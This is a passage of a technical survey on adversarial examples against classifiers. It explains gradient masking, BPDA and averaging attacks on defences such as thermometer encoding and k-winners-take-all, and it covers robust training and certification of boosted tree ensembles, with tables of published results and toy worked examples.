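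"Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning" tested this on defensive distillation, which trains a network on another network's softened probabilities. The fast gradient sign method had little success when applied directly to a distilled MNIST network. But images made by attacking an undistilled substitute network fooled the distilled network at every distillation setting tested. The paper suggests that distillation shrinks the gradients near the training points, while the substitute keeps the gradients that the attack needs.

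They also tested adversarial training, which adds adversarial examples to the training data. The next table shows how often attacks fooled the trained network, for two perturbation sizes in training and two in the attack.

| ε in training | ε in the attack | Direct attack | Attack through a substitute |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.3 | 10.12% | 38.54% |
| 0.15 | 0.4 | 43.29% | 71.25% |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.91% | 1.31% |
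| 0.3 | 0.4 | 29.56% | 10.30% |

An attacker with full access to the network could always use the substitute's examples too. When the direct attack does much worse than the substitute's, as it did after training at 0.15, it must be missing adversarial examples. After training at 0.3, both attacks almost always failed at that size, which suggests real robustness, although one-step attacks can't prove it.

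### Three ways to spoil a gradient

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences accepted at the 2018 International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers of all nine claimed, without formal proof, that their defences were robust against attackers with full access to the model. Seven relied on masked gradients, and Athalye and colleagues broke six of those completely and one partly. The other two were forms of adversarial training, and the researchers could not refute their robustness claims.

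They use the name "obfuscated gradients" for masking that follows from a defence's design, and they describe three kinds.

| Kind | Cause | Way round it |
|---|---|---|
| Shattered | A non-differentiable step or numerical error makes the gradient missing or wrong | Use the slope of a smooth stand-in |
| Stochastic | The defence makes random changes at prediction time | Average the gradient over many random draws |
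| Vanishing or exploding | A very long computation makes the gradient too small or too large | Search over other variables that keep the slopes usable |

Boosted trees have shattered gradients, because their slopes are zero or undefined everywhere.

The attack with a smooth stand-in is called backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). To compute a network's gradient, software runs a forward pass to calculate the output, then a backward pass through the layers to find the slopes. BPDA runs the real model forward, including its discrete step, but on the backward pass it replaces the step's slope with that of a similar smooth function. If the step only cleans up an image and returns something close to the original, the stand-in can be a function that returns its input, which has a slope of 1.

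The resulting gradient is approximate, so the attack often needs more iterations. But the attack still tests each altered input on the real model, so any adversarial example it finds does fool that model. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function on both the forward and backward passes was far less effective or failed altogether.

The same idea works on the toy ensemble. Suppose the stand-in replaces each stump's jump with a ramp 0.10 wide, centred on the threshold. The ramp's slope is the size of the jump divided by 0.10. At x = (0.48, 0.30), the input lies on all three ramps:

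- For x₁, the jumps of 1.2 and 0.6 give a total slope of 18.
- For x₂, the jump of 0.9 gives a slope of 9.

The fast gradient sign method at ε = 0.02 now raises both features and reaches (0.50, 0.32), where the real score is +0.5. This point is an adversarial example at the minimal L-infinity distance.

If the ramps were only 0.01 wide, the input would lie on none of them, and the attack would fail again. So an attack of this kind may fail only because the attacker chose a poor stand-in.

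### Two discrete defences that failed

Two defences for neural networks show how much a reported accuracy can depend on the attack used to measure it. The table gives accuracy on CIFAR-10 under L-infinity changes of about 0.031.

| Defence | Accuracy under the designers' attacks | Accuracy under a later adaptive attack |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |
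| k-winners-take-all | 13.1% | 0% |
| k-winners-take-all with adversarial training | About 50% | 0.16% |

An adaptive attack is one that the attacker designs for a particular defence after learning how it works.

**Thermometer encoding** was one of the seven ICLR defences that relied on masking. It compares each pixel value with a series of evenly spaced levels and records whether the value exceeds each one. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tree makes the same kind of comparison, but here a neural network processes the results.

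The designers tested the defence with an attack they had built for discrete inputs. Athalye and colleagues instead used BPDA, with this stand-in for the answer at level k of l:

min(max(x − k/l, 0), 1).

Its slope is 1 wherever the pixel value x is above the level, so the attack again had a direction to follow and reduced the defence's accuracy to zero. When adversarial training was added, the defended network kept 30% accuracy, compared with 47% for an ordinary network with adversarial training. The researchers explain that the defended network had trained against the weaker attack and so had not adapted to the stronger one.

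**k-winners-take-all** puts the discontinuity inside the network. *Enhancing Adversarial Defense by k-Winners-Take-All* (Xiao, Zhong and Zheng, 2019) changes each layer so that it keeps its k largest values and sets the rest to zero. If k = 2 and a layer produces 0.90, 0.51, 0.50 and 0.10, it keeps only the first two. Raising the third value to 0.52 makes it replace the second, and the next layer's input changes abruptly.

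The defense was designed to destroy the gradient. Xiao and colleagues wrote that they knew of no smooth approximation that an attacker could use, and that the errors of any approximation would build up from layer to layer.

Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020), in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, broke it without one. They plotted the network's output near ordinary images and found short plateaus separated by jumps, even for changes of less than 0.1% of the pixel range. The gradient was correct on each plateau but irrelevant beyond it. They therefore averaged the gradient over 20,000 random points around the image, with noise about as large as the permitted change. The average gradient followed the output's broader trend, and 100 steps along it produced the results in the table.

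An attacker can average the trees' scores over noisy copies of the input. Averaging gradients would not work, because they are all zero. Adding random noise with a standard deviation of 0.02 to each feature of the toy input makes the average score change smoothly as the input moves, with a slope of about 25 along x₁ and 6 along x₂. Averaging turns each jump into a gradual rise, much as the ramps do.

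The discontinuity of the k-winners-take-all activation hurt the adversarially trained version most. In Xiao and colleagues' tests, an ordinary network with adversarial training kept 43.6% accuracy. Tramèr and colleagues conclude that the activation makes adversarial training worse.

### A random forest on top of a network

A third defence uses actual trees. In *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks Using Random Forest*, Ding, Wang and colleagues (2019) removed the last layers of a trained network and trained a forest on the output of the remaining layers. They argued that nobody could approximate a gradient through the forest.

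The next table shows how often four attacks succeeded on CIFAR-10 against VGG-16, a convolutional network, and against its forest version. In the first three rows, an attack succeeds only if it produces the wrong label the attacker chose, while in the last row any wrong label counts.

| Attack | Original network | With a forest |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient attack on the model itself | 100% | 0% |
| ZOO, which estimates slopes by nudging pixels | 86.8% | 3.6% |
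| Examples made on the original network | 100% | 9.7% |
| Examples made on a substitute, ε = 0.1 | 70.3% | 69.7% |

The gradient attack fails simply because it can't get a gradient through the forest. ZOO has a similar problem, since a small nudge usually leaves every tree's output unchanged. The defence therefore looks very effective in the first three rows, especially as the forest reduced accuracy on unaltered images only from 93.5% to 90.6%. But neither attack result shows how far away the adversarial examples are.

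The third attack does not need the forest's gradient, but it made changes that only just crossed the original network's decision boundary. Its success also depended heavily on which layers the forest replaced. Ding and colleagues found that 57.3% of the examples transferred when they attached a forest of 300 trees near the end of VGG-16, compared with 5.6% when they attached one after the seventh activation layer. The lack of a gradient can't explain this difference because neither forest has one. The version with the earlier forest was also less accurate, at 84.4% compared with 93.6%.

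The substitute attack gives the clearest comparison because it doesn't need gradients from either target, and it worked almost equally well on both. The same was true on AlexNet, another network, where it succeeded 47.2% of the time without the forest and 44.9% with it.

Ding and colleagues also ran a label-only attack of at most 100 steps. On VGG-16, the average L2 size of the changes was 5.66 without the forest and 5.74 with it. On MNIST, the forest reduced it from 16.6 to 11.1, so the forest version was easier to evade by this measure. They also counted longer attack times in the defence's favour. Athalye and colleagues reject that reasoning because a model is no more robust if an attack takes ten seconds instead of one.

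An adaptive test would run the real forest on the forward pass and use a smooth stand-in on the backward pass, such as the layers the forest replaced or a small network trained to imitate the forest. Ding and colleagues did not try this, and nobody appears to have published such a test since. The forest is the only one of the three defences whose robustness to an adaptive gradient attack remains unknown.

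### How researchers test newer discrete defences

Several defences from 2025 and 2026 use quantisation, which replaces a network's internal values with the nearest entries in a fixed list. *Vector Quantized Information Bottleneck Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks on Modulation Classifiers* (2026) applies it to classifiers of radio signals. The quantised version stayed above 95% accuracy under gradient attacks that made small to medium changes to the input. At ε = 0.1, a similar model without quantisation fell to 84% under the fast gradient sign method and to 54% under projected gradient descent.

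This comparison is evidence of robustness only if the attacks had a usable gradient through the quantiser. Otherwise, the attacks could fail on the quantised model and succeed on the continuous one even if both were equally fragile.

*QCLR* (2026), a defence for systems that recognise human actions from skeleton data, addresses this problem by using BPDA to get gradients through the quantiser and running projected gradient descent for 300 steps. The evaluation also includes a black-box attack that always succeeds by design, so the researchers compare how much it distorts the movement instead of how often it works.

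An attacker who uses a stand-in can still choose a poor measure of progress. *On the Adversarial Robustness of Discrete Image Tokenizers* (2026) compares four measures for attacking models that turn images into discrete codes. Measuring the attack's effect before quantisation worked best in nearly every case, probably because rounding makes many different changes look identical. The gradients were the same whether the effect was measured before or after quantisation, but the attack also used the measure to choose its strongest altered image.

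Spiking neural networks raise the same issue. Their neurons fire when an internal voltage crosses a threshold, so training already relies on a smooth substitute for the step's slope. Attackers often reuse that substitute, but *Adversarially Robust Spiking Neural Networks with Sparse Connectivity* (2025) warns that this can make an attack ineffective. The study instead tries several substitute slopes until one works, which would be like trying ramps of several widths in the toy ensemble. It also uses Square Attack, a random search that relies on the model's scores.

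*On the Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks Trained by Local Learning* (2025) reports gradient masking in spiking networks that learn by local rules. The researchers attack such a network by copying its weights into a second spiking network that provides usable gradients.

Rajhans and Khawarev retrained XGBoost on examples made with Square Attack. On a network traffic dataset, its robustness scores rose by 0.075 against Square Attack, 0.045 against ZOO and 0.081 against HopSkipJump, a label-only attack. They see the gains against the two attacks not used in training as a sign that the decision boundary actually became harder to cross. The HopSkipJump result is the better evidence, since ZOO's slope estimates are unreliable on trees. All three attacks are heuristic, so the smallest perturbations that change the model's predictions could have grown by much less than the scores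 suggest.

### The signs of masking in a boosted tree model

Athalye and colleagues list five behaviours that suggest an attack is failing because of masked gradients. The table shows how they apply to an ordinary boosted tree model under a plain gradient attack.

| Sign | Does it appear? |
|---|---|
| One-step attacks beat attacks with many steps | No, because both return the input unchanged |
| Black-box attacks beat attacks with full access | Yes, because label-only searches succeed where the gradient attack finds nothing |
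| The attack fails even with no limit on the change | Yes, because the gradient is zero at any ε |
| Random sampling finds examples that the gradient attack misses | Often |
| A larger permitted change doesn't raise the success rate | Yes, because it stays at zero |

Random sampling is enough to evade the toy ensemble. If each feature of the input (0.48, 0.30) moves by a random amount of up to 0.03 in either direction, the label flips one time in six. The rate may be much lower with hundreds of features, because their effects partly cancel.

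A gradient can also be masked without showing these signs. Xiao and colleagues checked whether black-box attacks beat gradient attacks on k-winners-take-all and found the opposite. Without adversarial training, their network kept 62.6% accuracy against transferred examples and only 13.3% against projected gradient descent. But their only black-box attacks were transfer attacks. Tramèr and colleagues point out that even the best transfer attacks usually succeed less than half the time, so they can't refute a claim of robust accuracy below roughly 50%. *Beware the Black-Box* (2020) also describes the transfer attack as weak and notes that Xiao and colleagues did not consider an attacker who could query the network and had its training data.

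Passing a list of checks is therefore limited evidence. *MPD-SGR* (2025), which proposes a defence for spiking networks, ran five tests for masking and found no sign of it. This makes its results more credible but doesn't rule out a better attack.

Signs of masking may have a cause unrelated to the model. Carlini (2024), in *Cutting through buggy adversarial example defenses*, traced the signs in a defence called Sabre to a bug in its evaluation code. Fixing one line reduced the defence's accuracy under attack to 0%.

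### Robust models can also lack a gradient

A model without a gradient is not necessarily fragile. Tramèr and colleagues give the example of rounding an ordinary network's final scores extremely finely. Every gradient becomes zero or undefined, but almost every label stays the same, so the network is about as easy to evade as before. A robust network would therefore remain robust after rounding.

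Andriushchenko and Hein trained ordinary and robust boosted trees on the digits 2 and 6. Both models are step functions, so a gradient attack would leave every image unchanged, and each model's measured robust error would equal its ordinary test error. The next table compares that error with the exact robust error at ε = 0.3.

| Model | Robust error a gradient attack would report | Exact robust error |
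|---|---|---|
| Ordinary boosted trees | 0.4% | 89.6% |
| Robust boosted trees | 0.7% | 3.8% |

The gradient attack ranks the models in the wrong order, with the ordinary one slightly ahead.

Most signs of masking appear for both models, because the gradient attack fails on both. These signs show that the attack is unsuitable, but not whether the model is fragile. The difference between the two columns reveals the fragility. The gradient attack misses adversarial examples for 89.2% of images with the ordinary model and 3.1% with the robust one.

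## Can trees be made robust, and does their structure help?

The robust boosted trees in that last comparison are step functions like the ordinary ones, so training alone can make such a model much harder to evade. The first attempt to make tree ensembles robust through training used their own adversarial examples as training data.

### Training on adversarial examples

In 2015, Kantchelian and colleagues hardened their boosted model for the digits 2 and 6 by retraining it repeatedly. In each round, they used their fast greedy attack to alter up to 10 pixels in each of the 11,876 training images. They then added the altered images, correctly labeled, to the training data and trained a new model of 1,000 trees. After 60 rounds, they had added more than 700,000 images. The first few rounds made the model easier to evade, but by the end the median number of pixels an attacker had to change had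 risen from 8 to 30.

The 2016 version, called adversarial boosting, creates the examples during a single training run. Before adding each tree, the software attacks the model built so far, changing up to 28 pixels per image, and trains the next tree on both the altered and original images. Over 1,000 trees, this produced the more than 11 million altered images mentioned earlier. The hardened model had a test error of 0.20%, compared with 0.25% for the ordinary one.

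In both versions, the hardened model was harder to evade under L0 but easier under the other three measures. Two hypothetical models show how this can happen. Both correctly classify an image with a score of 3.95. In model A, each useful pixel is 0.20 from a threshold, and crossing it lowers the score by 1.0. Model B relies on many more pixels, each 0.01 from a threshold, and each crossing lowers the score by only 0.1.

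| Smallest change that flips the label | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | 4 | 40 |
| L1 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| L2 | 0.40 | 0.063 |
| L-infinity | 0.20 | 0.01 |

Model B is ten times as hard to evade under L0 but easier to evade under the other three measures. An L0 attacker can move a pixel across its whole range, so a threshold 0.20 away gives no more protection than one 0.01 away. Training against that attacker rewards a model for using more pixels, but not for keeping its thresholds away from the data. Kantchelian and colleagues did not publish the hardened model's thresholds, so this explanation is plausible but unconfirmed.

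Chen and colleagues suggest another cause. In adversarial boosting, the first trees aren't trained on the adversarial examples that later rounds produce, and these fragile trees stay in the final model. A neural network doesn't have this problem, because adversarial training keeps adjusting all its weights. But fragile early trees can't be the whole explanation, because the 2015 procedure retrained all 1,000 trees in every round and robustness under the other three measures still fell.

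Hardening against L-infinity changes is safer for L1 and L2, because for any change δ

‖δ‖∞ ≤ ‖δ‖₂ ≤ ‖δ‖₁.

If no change with an L-infinity size below 0.3 flips a label, then no change with an L1 or L2 size below 0.3 does either. This guarantees almost nothing for L0, since changing one pixel by 0.4 already exceeds the L-infinity limit.

### Choosing each split for the worst case

Chen and colleagues changed how the software picks a split instead of adding examples. Let S(j, η, I) be the usual score for splitting the examples I on feature j at threshold η. Their robust score is the lowest value that an attacker can force by moving each example by up to ε:

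RS(j, η, I) = min over I′ of S(j, η, I′),

where I′ is any set of examples that the attacker can produce from I. The software chooses the feature and threshold with the highest robust score. This is a max-min problem, because the software maximises a score that the attacker minimises.

Only examples within ε of the threshold on feature j can change sides. If there are k of them, the attacker has 2ᵏ ways to divide them between the two branches, which is too many to check at every candidate split. For boosted trees, the method checks four: the examples all stay where they are, all go left, all go right, or all switch sides.

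The earlier node with four examples shows the effect. A and B are labeled −1, and C and D are labeled +1. A threshold of 0.49 on x₁ separates the two classes perfectly, but B (at 0.48) and C (at 0.50) are both within ε = 0.05 of it. The table gives XGBoost's split score for squared loss, starting from a prediction of zero, with λ = 1 and no penalty for extra leaves.

| Attacker's choice | Left branch | Right branch | Score |
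|---|---|---|---|
| Leave B and C | A, B | C, D | 1.33 |
| Send both right | A | B, C, D | 0.375 |
| Send both left | A, B, C | D | 0.375 |
| Swap them | A, C | B, D | 0 |

The robust score of this split is 0. The other perfect split, at 0.50 on x₂, has no example within 0.05 of it, so it keeps its score of 1.33. Ordinary training scores the two splits equally, while robust training chooses the second.

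Chen and colleagues built this rule into XGBoost. The next table compares ordinary and robust models on the tasks where the exact solver finished. Each distance is the average minimal perturbation, measured in the L-infinity norm.

| Dataset | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, robust | Distance, ordinary | Distance, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 96.4% | 97.8% | 0.201 | 0.406 |
| diabetes | 77.3% | 78.6% | 0.047 | 0.114 |
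| cod-rna | 96.5% | 88.0% | 0.034 | 0.054 |
| ijcnn1 | 98.0% | 95.9% | 0.031 | 0.037 |
| MNIST, 2 vs 6 | 99.8% | 99.7% | 0.064 | 0.315 |

The digits gained the most, with almost no loss of accuracy. Their average L2 distance also rose from 0.182 to 0.781, and their L1 distance from 0.721 to 1.843. On cod-rna, the model lost 8.5 points of accuracy and gained 0.02 in average distance. Chen and colleagues trained that model with ε = 0.2, nearly four times the average distance it achieved, so training with a given ε doesn't guarantee robustness to changes of that size.

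Robust splitting may work by finding gaps in the data, which would explain the difference between datasets. Most MNIST pixels are at 0 or 1, so a threshold can fall in the wide gap between them. If a feature's values are spread continuously and the two classes overlap, every useful threshold has examples close to it.

The robust models often needed deeper trees to match the ordinary models' accuracy. Making ordinary trees shallower was not a substitute for robust splitting, since on MNIST, ordinary models of every depth Chen and colleagues tried were much easier to evade than the robust ones.

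The four cases are only a sample of what an attacker can do, so the true worst score may be lower. Training is also greedy, assessing an attack at one node before the rest of the tree exists, whereas a real attacker sees the finished model.

### Adding up the worst leaves

Andriushchenko and Hein avoid sampling attacks by using the per-tree certificate described earlier as a training target. For an input x with label y, the certificate follows from the inequality

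min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of Σₜ y·fₜ(x + δ) ≥ Σₜ min over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of y·fₜ(x + δ).

On the left, the attacker must choose one change δ for all the trees, while on the right the attacker can choose the worst change for each tree separately. This extra freedom means the right-hand side can't be larger than the left. If the right-hand side is positive, no permitted change flips the label.

Finding the worst leaf of one tree is quick, taking time proportional to the number of leaves. The software starts at the root, follows every branch that some value within ε of the input would lead to, and records the worst leaf it finds.

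The toy input (0.48, 0.30) has the label −1, so the worst leaf is the one with the highest output.

| Stump | Highest output at ε = 0.01 | Highest output at ε = 0.02 |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ ≥ 0.50 | −0.6 | +0.6 |
| x₁ ≥ 0.49 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| x₂ ≥ 0.33 | −0.4 | −0.4 |
| Sum | −0.7 | +0.5 |

At 0.01 the sum is negative, which certifies the label. At 0.02 it is positive, so the certificate fails. The model is in fact vulnerable at 0.02, because raising x₁ to 0.50 flips the label.

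The bound can also fail to certify an input that is safe. Suppose x₁ = 0.48 and an ensemble has two stumps. The first outputs +0.6 if x₁ is at least 0.50 and −0.7 otherwise. The second outputs +0.6 if x₁ is below 0.46 and −0.7 otherwise. At ε = 0.03 each stump can reach +0.6, so the bound is +1.2. But x₁ can't be at least 0.50 and below 0.46 at once, so the highest score an attacker can reach is −0.1.

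For stumps, the software can remove this error by grouping the stumps by feature. For each feature, it sorts the thresholds, moves through the permitted range, and adds each stump's jump to a running total as it passes that stump's threshold. The worst total for each feature comes from a single value of that feature, so adding these worst totals gives the exact answer. The whole procedure takes O(T log T) time for T thresholds, because sorting is the slowest step.

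A deeper tree combines several features, so its worst case doesn't split up in this way. The per-tree bound is still exact if thresholds on the same feature in different trees are more than 2ε apart. Changing a feature by up to ε can then affect only one tree, so the attacker can reach every tree's worst leaf at once. Researchers call ensembles that meet this condition large-spread ensembles. The condition is hard to meet when a table has few features. With ε = 0.05 and features that run from 0 to 1, at most ten trees can use any one feature.

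### Training on the bound

Andriushchenko and Hein add trees that reduce the loss computed from this worst-case bound. In the earlier example of ten identical stumps, two training points lie 0.01 from the threshold with a functional margin of 3.0, so ordinary boosting gives each a weight of only 0.05. With ε = 0.02, an attacker can flip all ten stumps, so the worst-case margin is −3.0 and each point's weight becomes exp(3), or about 20. The next tree is therefore fitted mainly to these two points.

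Their method also chooses the middle of the range when several thresholds give the same loss, and it prunes each new tree so that the bound on the training loss always falls. However, its training time grows with the square of the number of examples, n, in the worst case, compared with n log n for XGBoost.

The comparison covers four ways of training trees four levels deep. Adversarial training here uses L-infinity examples, whereas Kantchelian and colleagues used L0 examples. All entries are exact robust errors, in per cent.

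| Data | ε | Ordinary | Adversarial training | Robust splitting | Worst-leaf bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| breast-cancer | 0.3 | 81.0 | 27.0 | 13.1 | 6.6 |
| diabetes | 0.05 | 55.2 | 46.8 | 40.3 | 35.7 |
| Digits 2 and 6 | 0.3 | 89.6 | 15.1 | 6.9 | 3.8 |
| Sandals and sneakers | 0.1 | 99.8 | 14.1 | 13.2 | 8.0 |
| Signs, 100 and roadworks | 8/255 | 6.0 | 8.4 | 9.7 | 4.7 |
| Signs, 30 and 70 | 8/255 | 31.4 | 26.7 | 28.8 | 20.9 |

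Training on the bound gives the lowest robust error in every row. On the first pair of traffic signs, the other two methods made the trees easier to evade than ordinary training did. Training on the bound also raised test error there, to 2.6% compared with 0.9% for ordinary trees. On diabetes, 27.3 points of the best model's 35.7% robust error are mistakes it makes without any attack.

The bound became nearly exact for models trained with it. On the digits 2 and 6, it put such a model's robust error at no more than 4.1%, and the true value was 3.8%. For the ordinary model, the bound was 100% and the true value was 89.6%. A certificate that is quick to compute is therefore most informative for a model trained with it.

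The bound is also much faster to compute than the exact robust error. For the full ten-digit MNIST model at ε = 0.3, computing the bound on the whole test set took 4.6 seconds and showed that the robust error was at most 15.8%. The exact solver took 5.5 days to find the true figure, 12.5%. On Fashion-MNIST at ε = 0.1, the bound was 25.9% and took 4.2 seconds, while the solver took 3.3 days to find the exact error of 23.2%.

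### Hardened trees against hardened networks

Andriushchenko and Hein compared these models with published results from 2018 and 2019 for convolutional networks with certified robustness. The Fashion-MNIST network with large linear regions comes from an earlier paper that they co-wrote. For most of the networks, the robust error is known only to lie between the share of images on which an attack succeeded and the share that could not be certified as robust.

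| Data | Model | Test error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ε = 0.3 | Boosted trees | 2.7% | 12.5% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 1.7% | 6.1% to 8.1% |
| | Network, trained for easier verification | 2.7% | 8.0% to 19.3% |
| | Network, linear relaxation | 13.5% | 26.2% to 26.9% |
| Fashion-MNIST, ε = 0.1 | Boosted trees | 14.2% | 23.2% |
| | Network, large linear regions | 14.5% | 26.6% to 30.7% |
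| | Network, linear relaxation | 21.7% | 31.6% to 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10, ε = 8/255 | Boosted trees | 58.5% | 74.7% |
| | Network, interval bounds | 50.5% | 65.2% to 68.0% |
| | Network, learned verifier | 59.4% | 67.7% to 70.8% |
| | Network, trained for easier verification | 59.6% | 73.2% to 79.7% |
| | Network, linear relaxation | 71.3% | At most 78.2% |

The ranges allow firmer conclusions than ranking by certificates alone. On Fashion-MNIST, the trees were definitely more robust than both networks, because attacks succeeded on a larger share of images against each network than any attack could against the trees. On MNIST, the trees were more robust than one network and less robust than another. They had a better certificate than a third network, which was trained for easier verification, but that network's true robust error could still be lower. On CIFAR-10, two networks were definitely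 more robust than the trees, and the other two comparisons are undecided.

A network can also be robust without anyone being able to prove it. The adversarially trained network that Athalye and colleagues attacked kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10 at almost the same ε, while the trees' exact accuracy under attack was 25.3%. The 47% is an upper limit, since a better attack might lower it, but the gap is large.

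The comparison covers only images and networks from one short period, so it doesn't establish which kind of model is more robust today. Andriushchenko and Hein note that their methods mainly suit tabular data, for which the network literature had no standard benchmark. They attribute the trees' good results partly to certified training, which had restricted the networks so heavily that trees using individual pixels could compete with them.

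A certificate also covers only the kind of change it specifies. Their traffic-sign models relied on a few fixed pixels, and they warn that shifting an image by several pixels would ruin the predictions. Such a shift changes many pixels by large amounts, far outside the certified range.

### Attackers who can make only some changes

On tabular data, an attacker may be able to raise a feature but not lower it, or may have no control over it. *TREANT* (Calzavara, Lucchese and colleagues, 2019) describes such an attacker with a list of rules and a budget. A rule might let an applicant raise a declared income between 20,000 and 40,000 by up to 5,000, using 1 unit of the budget. With a budget of 2, the applicant could use this rule twice or combine it with another.

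When TREANT chooses a split during training, it considers every attack that the rules allow. However, an attacker can change plans once the tree is complete. For example, the best attack on a record at the root may be to leave it in the left branch, but later splits could make the right branch more attractive to the attacker. The calculation at the root would then be wrong. To prevent this, TREANT passes constraints down the tree and rejects later splits that could cause such a change.

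Calzavara and colleagues report that, under the strongest attack on three public datasets, their forests' AUROC was roughly 10% to 20% better than that of earlier methods. They also found robust splitting more fragile than adversarial boosting, the reverse of what Andriushchenko and Hein found on most of their datasets. The two studies used different attackers, which may explain the disagreement. Robust splitting assumes that every feature can move by ε in either direction, so it may defend against changes that a rule-based attacker can't make and fail to cover larger ones that the rules allow.

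Training that considers every attack takes time. In *On the Efficiency of Training Robust Decision Trees*, Gerlach, Anastacio and Hoos (2025) compared robust training methods on six tabular datasets, using at most 10,000 records from each. They gave each method 48 hours per dataset for training, tuning and exact verification. TREANT often failed to finish on the three largest datasets. Random forests with robust splits gave the best results for their training time, whether they chose splits with Chen and colleagues' rule or with Groot, a faster method that finds the best robust split exactly.

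Gerlach and colleagues verified models using Kantchelian and colleagues' formulation, and verification time rose steeply with the depth and number of trees. It didn't correlate with training time, and methods that were efficient to train and performed well typically produced models that took long to verify. They still describe exact verification as generally possible for tree models, but not for state-of-the-art neural networks.

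They also measured how large a change an attacker needs to succeed on about 10% of the inputs that an ordinary forest classifies correctly. On the larger or more complex datasets, attackers needed smaller changes when the trees were deeper. Adding trees made little difference once the forest had enough of them. This suggests limiting depth first when robustness matters, though Chen and colleagues' MNIST results show that shallow trees are not enough.

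### What the steps contribute

A tree's output is constant between thresholds, which protects it when the data lie far enough from those thresholds, as in the earlier comparison of stumps with a linear model. The protection comes from discarding small differences, and a network can do that too. If software rounds every pixel to 0 or 1 before passing it to a network, no change below 0.5 affects a pixel that started at 0 or 1. Rounding helps less on colour photographs, because their pixel values are spread across the range. If they are spread evenly, about 6% lie within 8/255 of a single threshold, and about 63% lie that close to one of ten evenly spaced thresholds. Using fewer thresholds leaves fewer values near one but discards more of the image. This trade-off may be one reason why trees did relatively badly on CIFAR-10, and why the thermometer encoding, which used many levels, gave so little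 protection.

Trees are also easier to certify than most networks, because each tree's output takes only a few values and software can list the ones an attacker can reach. Ease of certification depends on whether the worst case breaks into small parts that software can solve separately, not on whether the model lacks a gradient. Linear models have a gradient everywhere, yet an exact formula gives their minimal perturbations, while networks with the k-winners-take-all activation are discontinuous but have no certificate that is comparably quick to compute.

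Randomised smoothing classifies many noisy copies of an input and returns the most common label. If the noise is Gaussian with standard deviation σ and the winning label has probability p, the smoothed model's label can't change within an L2 distance of σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from the input, where Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the standard normal distribution function. For a neural network, researchers have to estimate p from many samples. For an ensemble of stumps, which are trees with a single split, software can compute p exactly if the noise on each feature is independent, by combining the features' possible contributions one feature at a time.

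With σ = 0.02, the label −1 has a probability of 0.831 at the toy input, which gives a certified L2 distance of 0.019. The original toy ensemble's minimal perturbation was 0.020, so the smoothed model is almost as hard to evade, even though its label probability changes gradually and has a slope everywhere, which gives an attacker a gradient to follow.

Monotone constraints, which XGBoost and LightGBM support, offer a different kind of protection: they prevent a model's score from falling when a chosen feature rises. Suppose a positive score means "malware" and an attacker can add content to a program but can't remove any without breaking it. If every feature counts some kind of content and the model is monotone in all of them, adding content can never hide the malware.

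The toy ensemble is already monotone, because each stump's output is higher when its comparison holds. At (0.50, 0.33) its score is +1.4, and no increase in either feature can lower it. But an attacker who can also reduce features can bring the score to −0.4 by lowering x₁ by slightly more than 0.01. A monotonicity constraint blocks attacks in only one direction, so the model can still be evaded through close thresholds in the other. The constraint can also reduce accuracy if a feature's true effect rises and then falls.

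When a model is monotone in every feature, its L-infinity robustness is easy to check exactly, even for deep trees. The worst attack moves every feature by ε in a known direction, as it does for Moshkovitz and colleagues' stumps, so one prediction is enough to tell whether the label can change. A neural network with non-negative weights and increasing activation functions is also monotone, so it has the same protection and can be checked the same way, even though it has a gradient.
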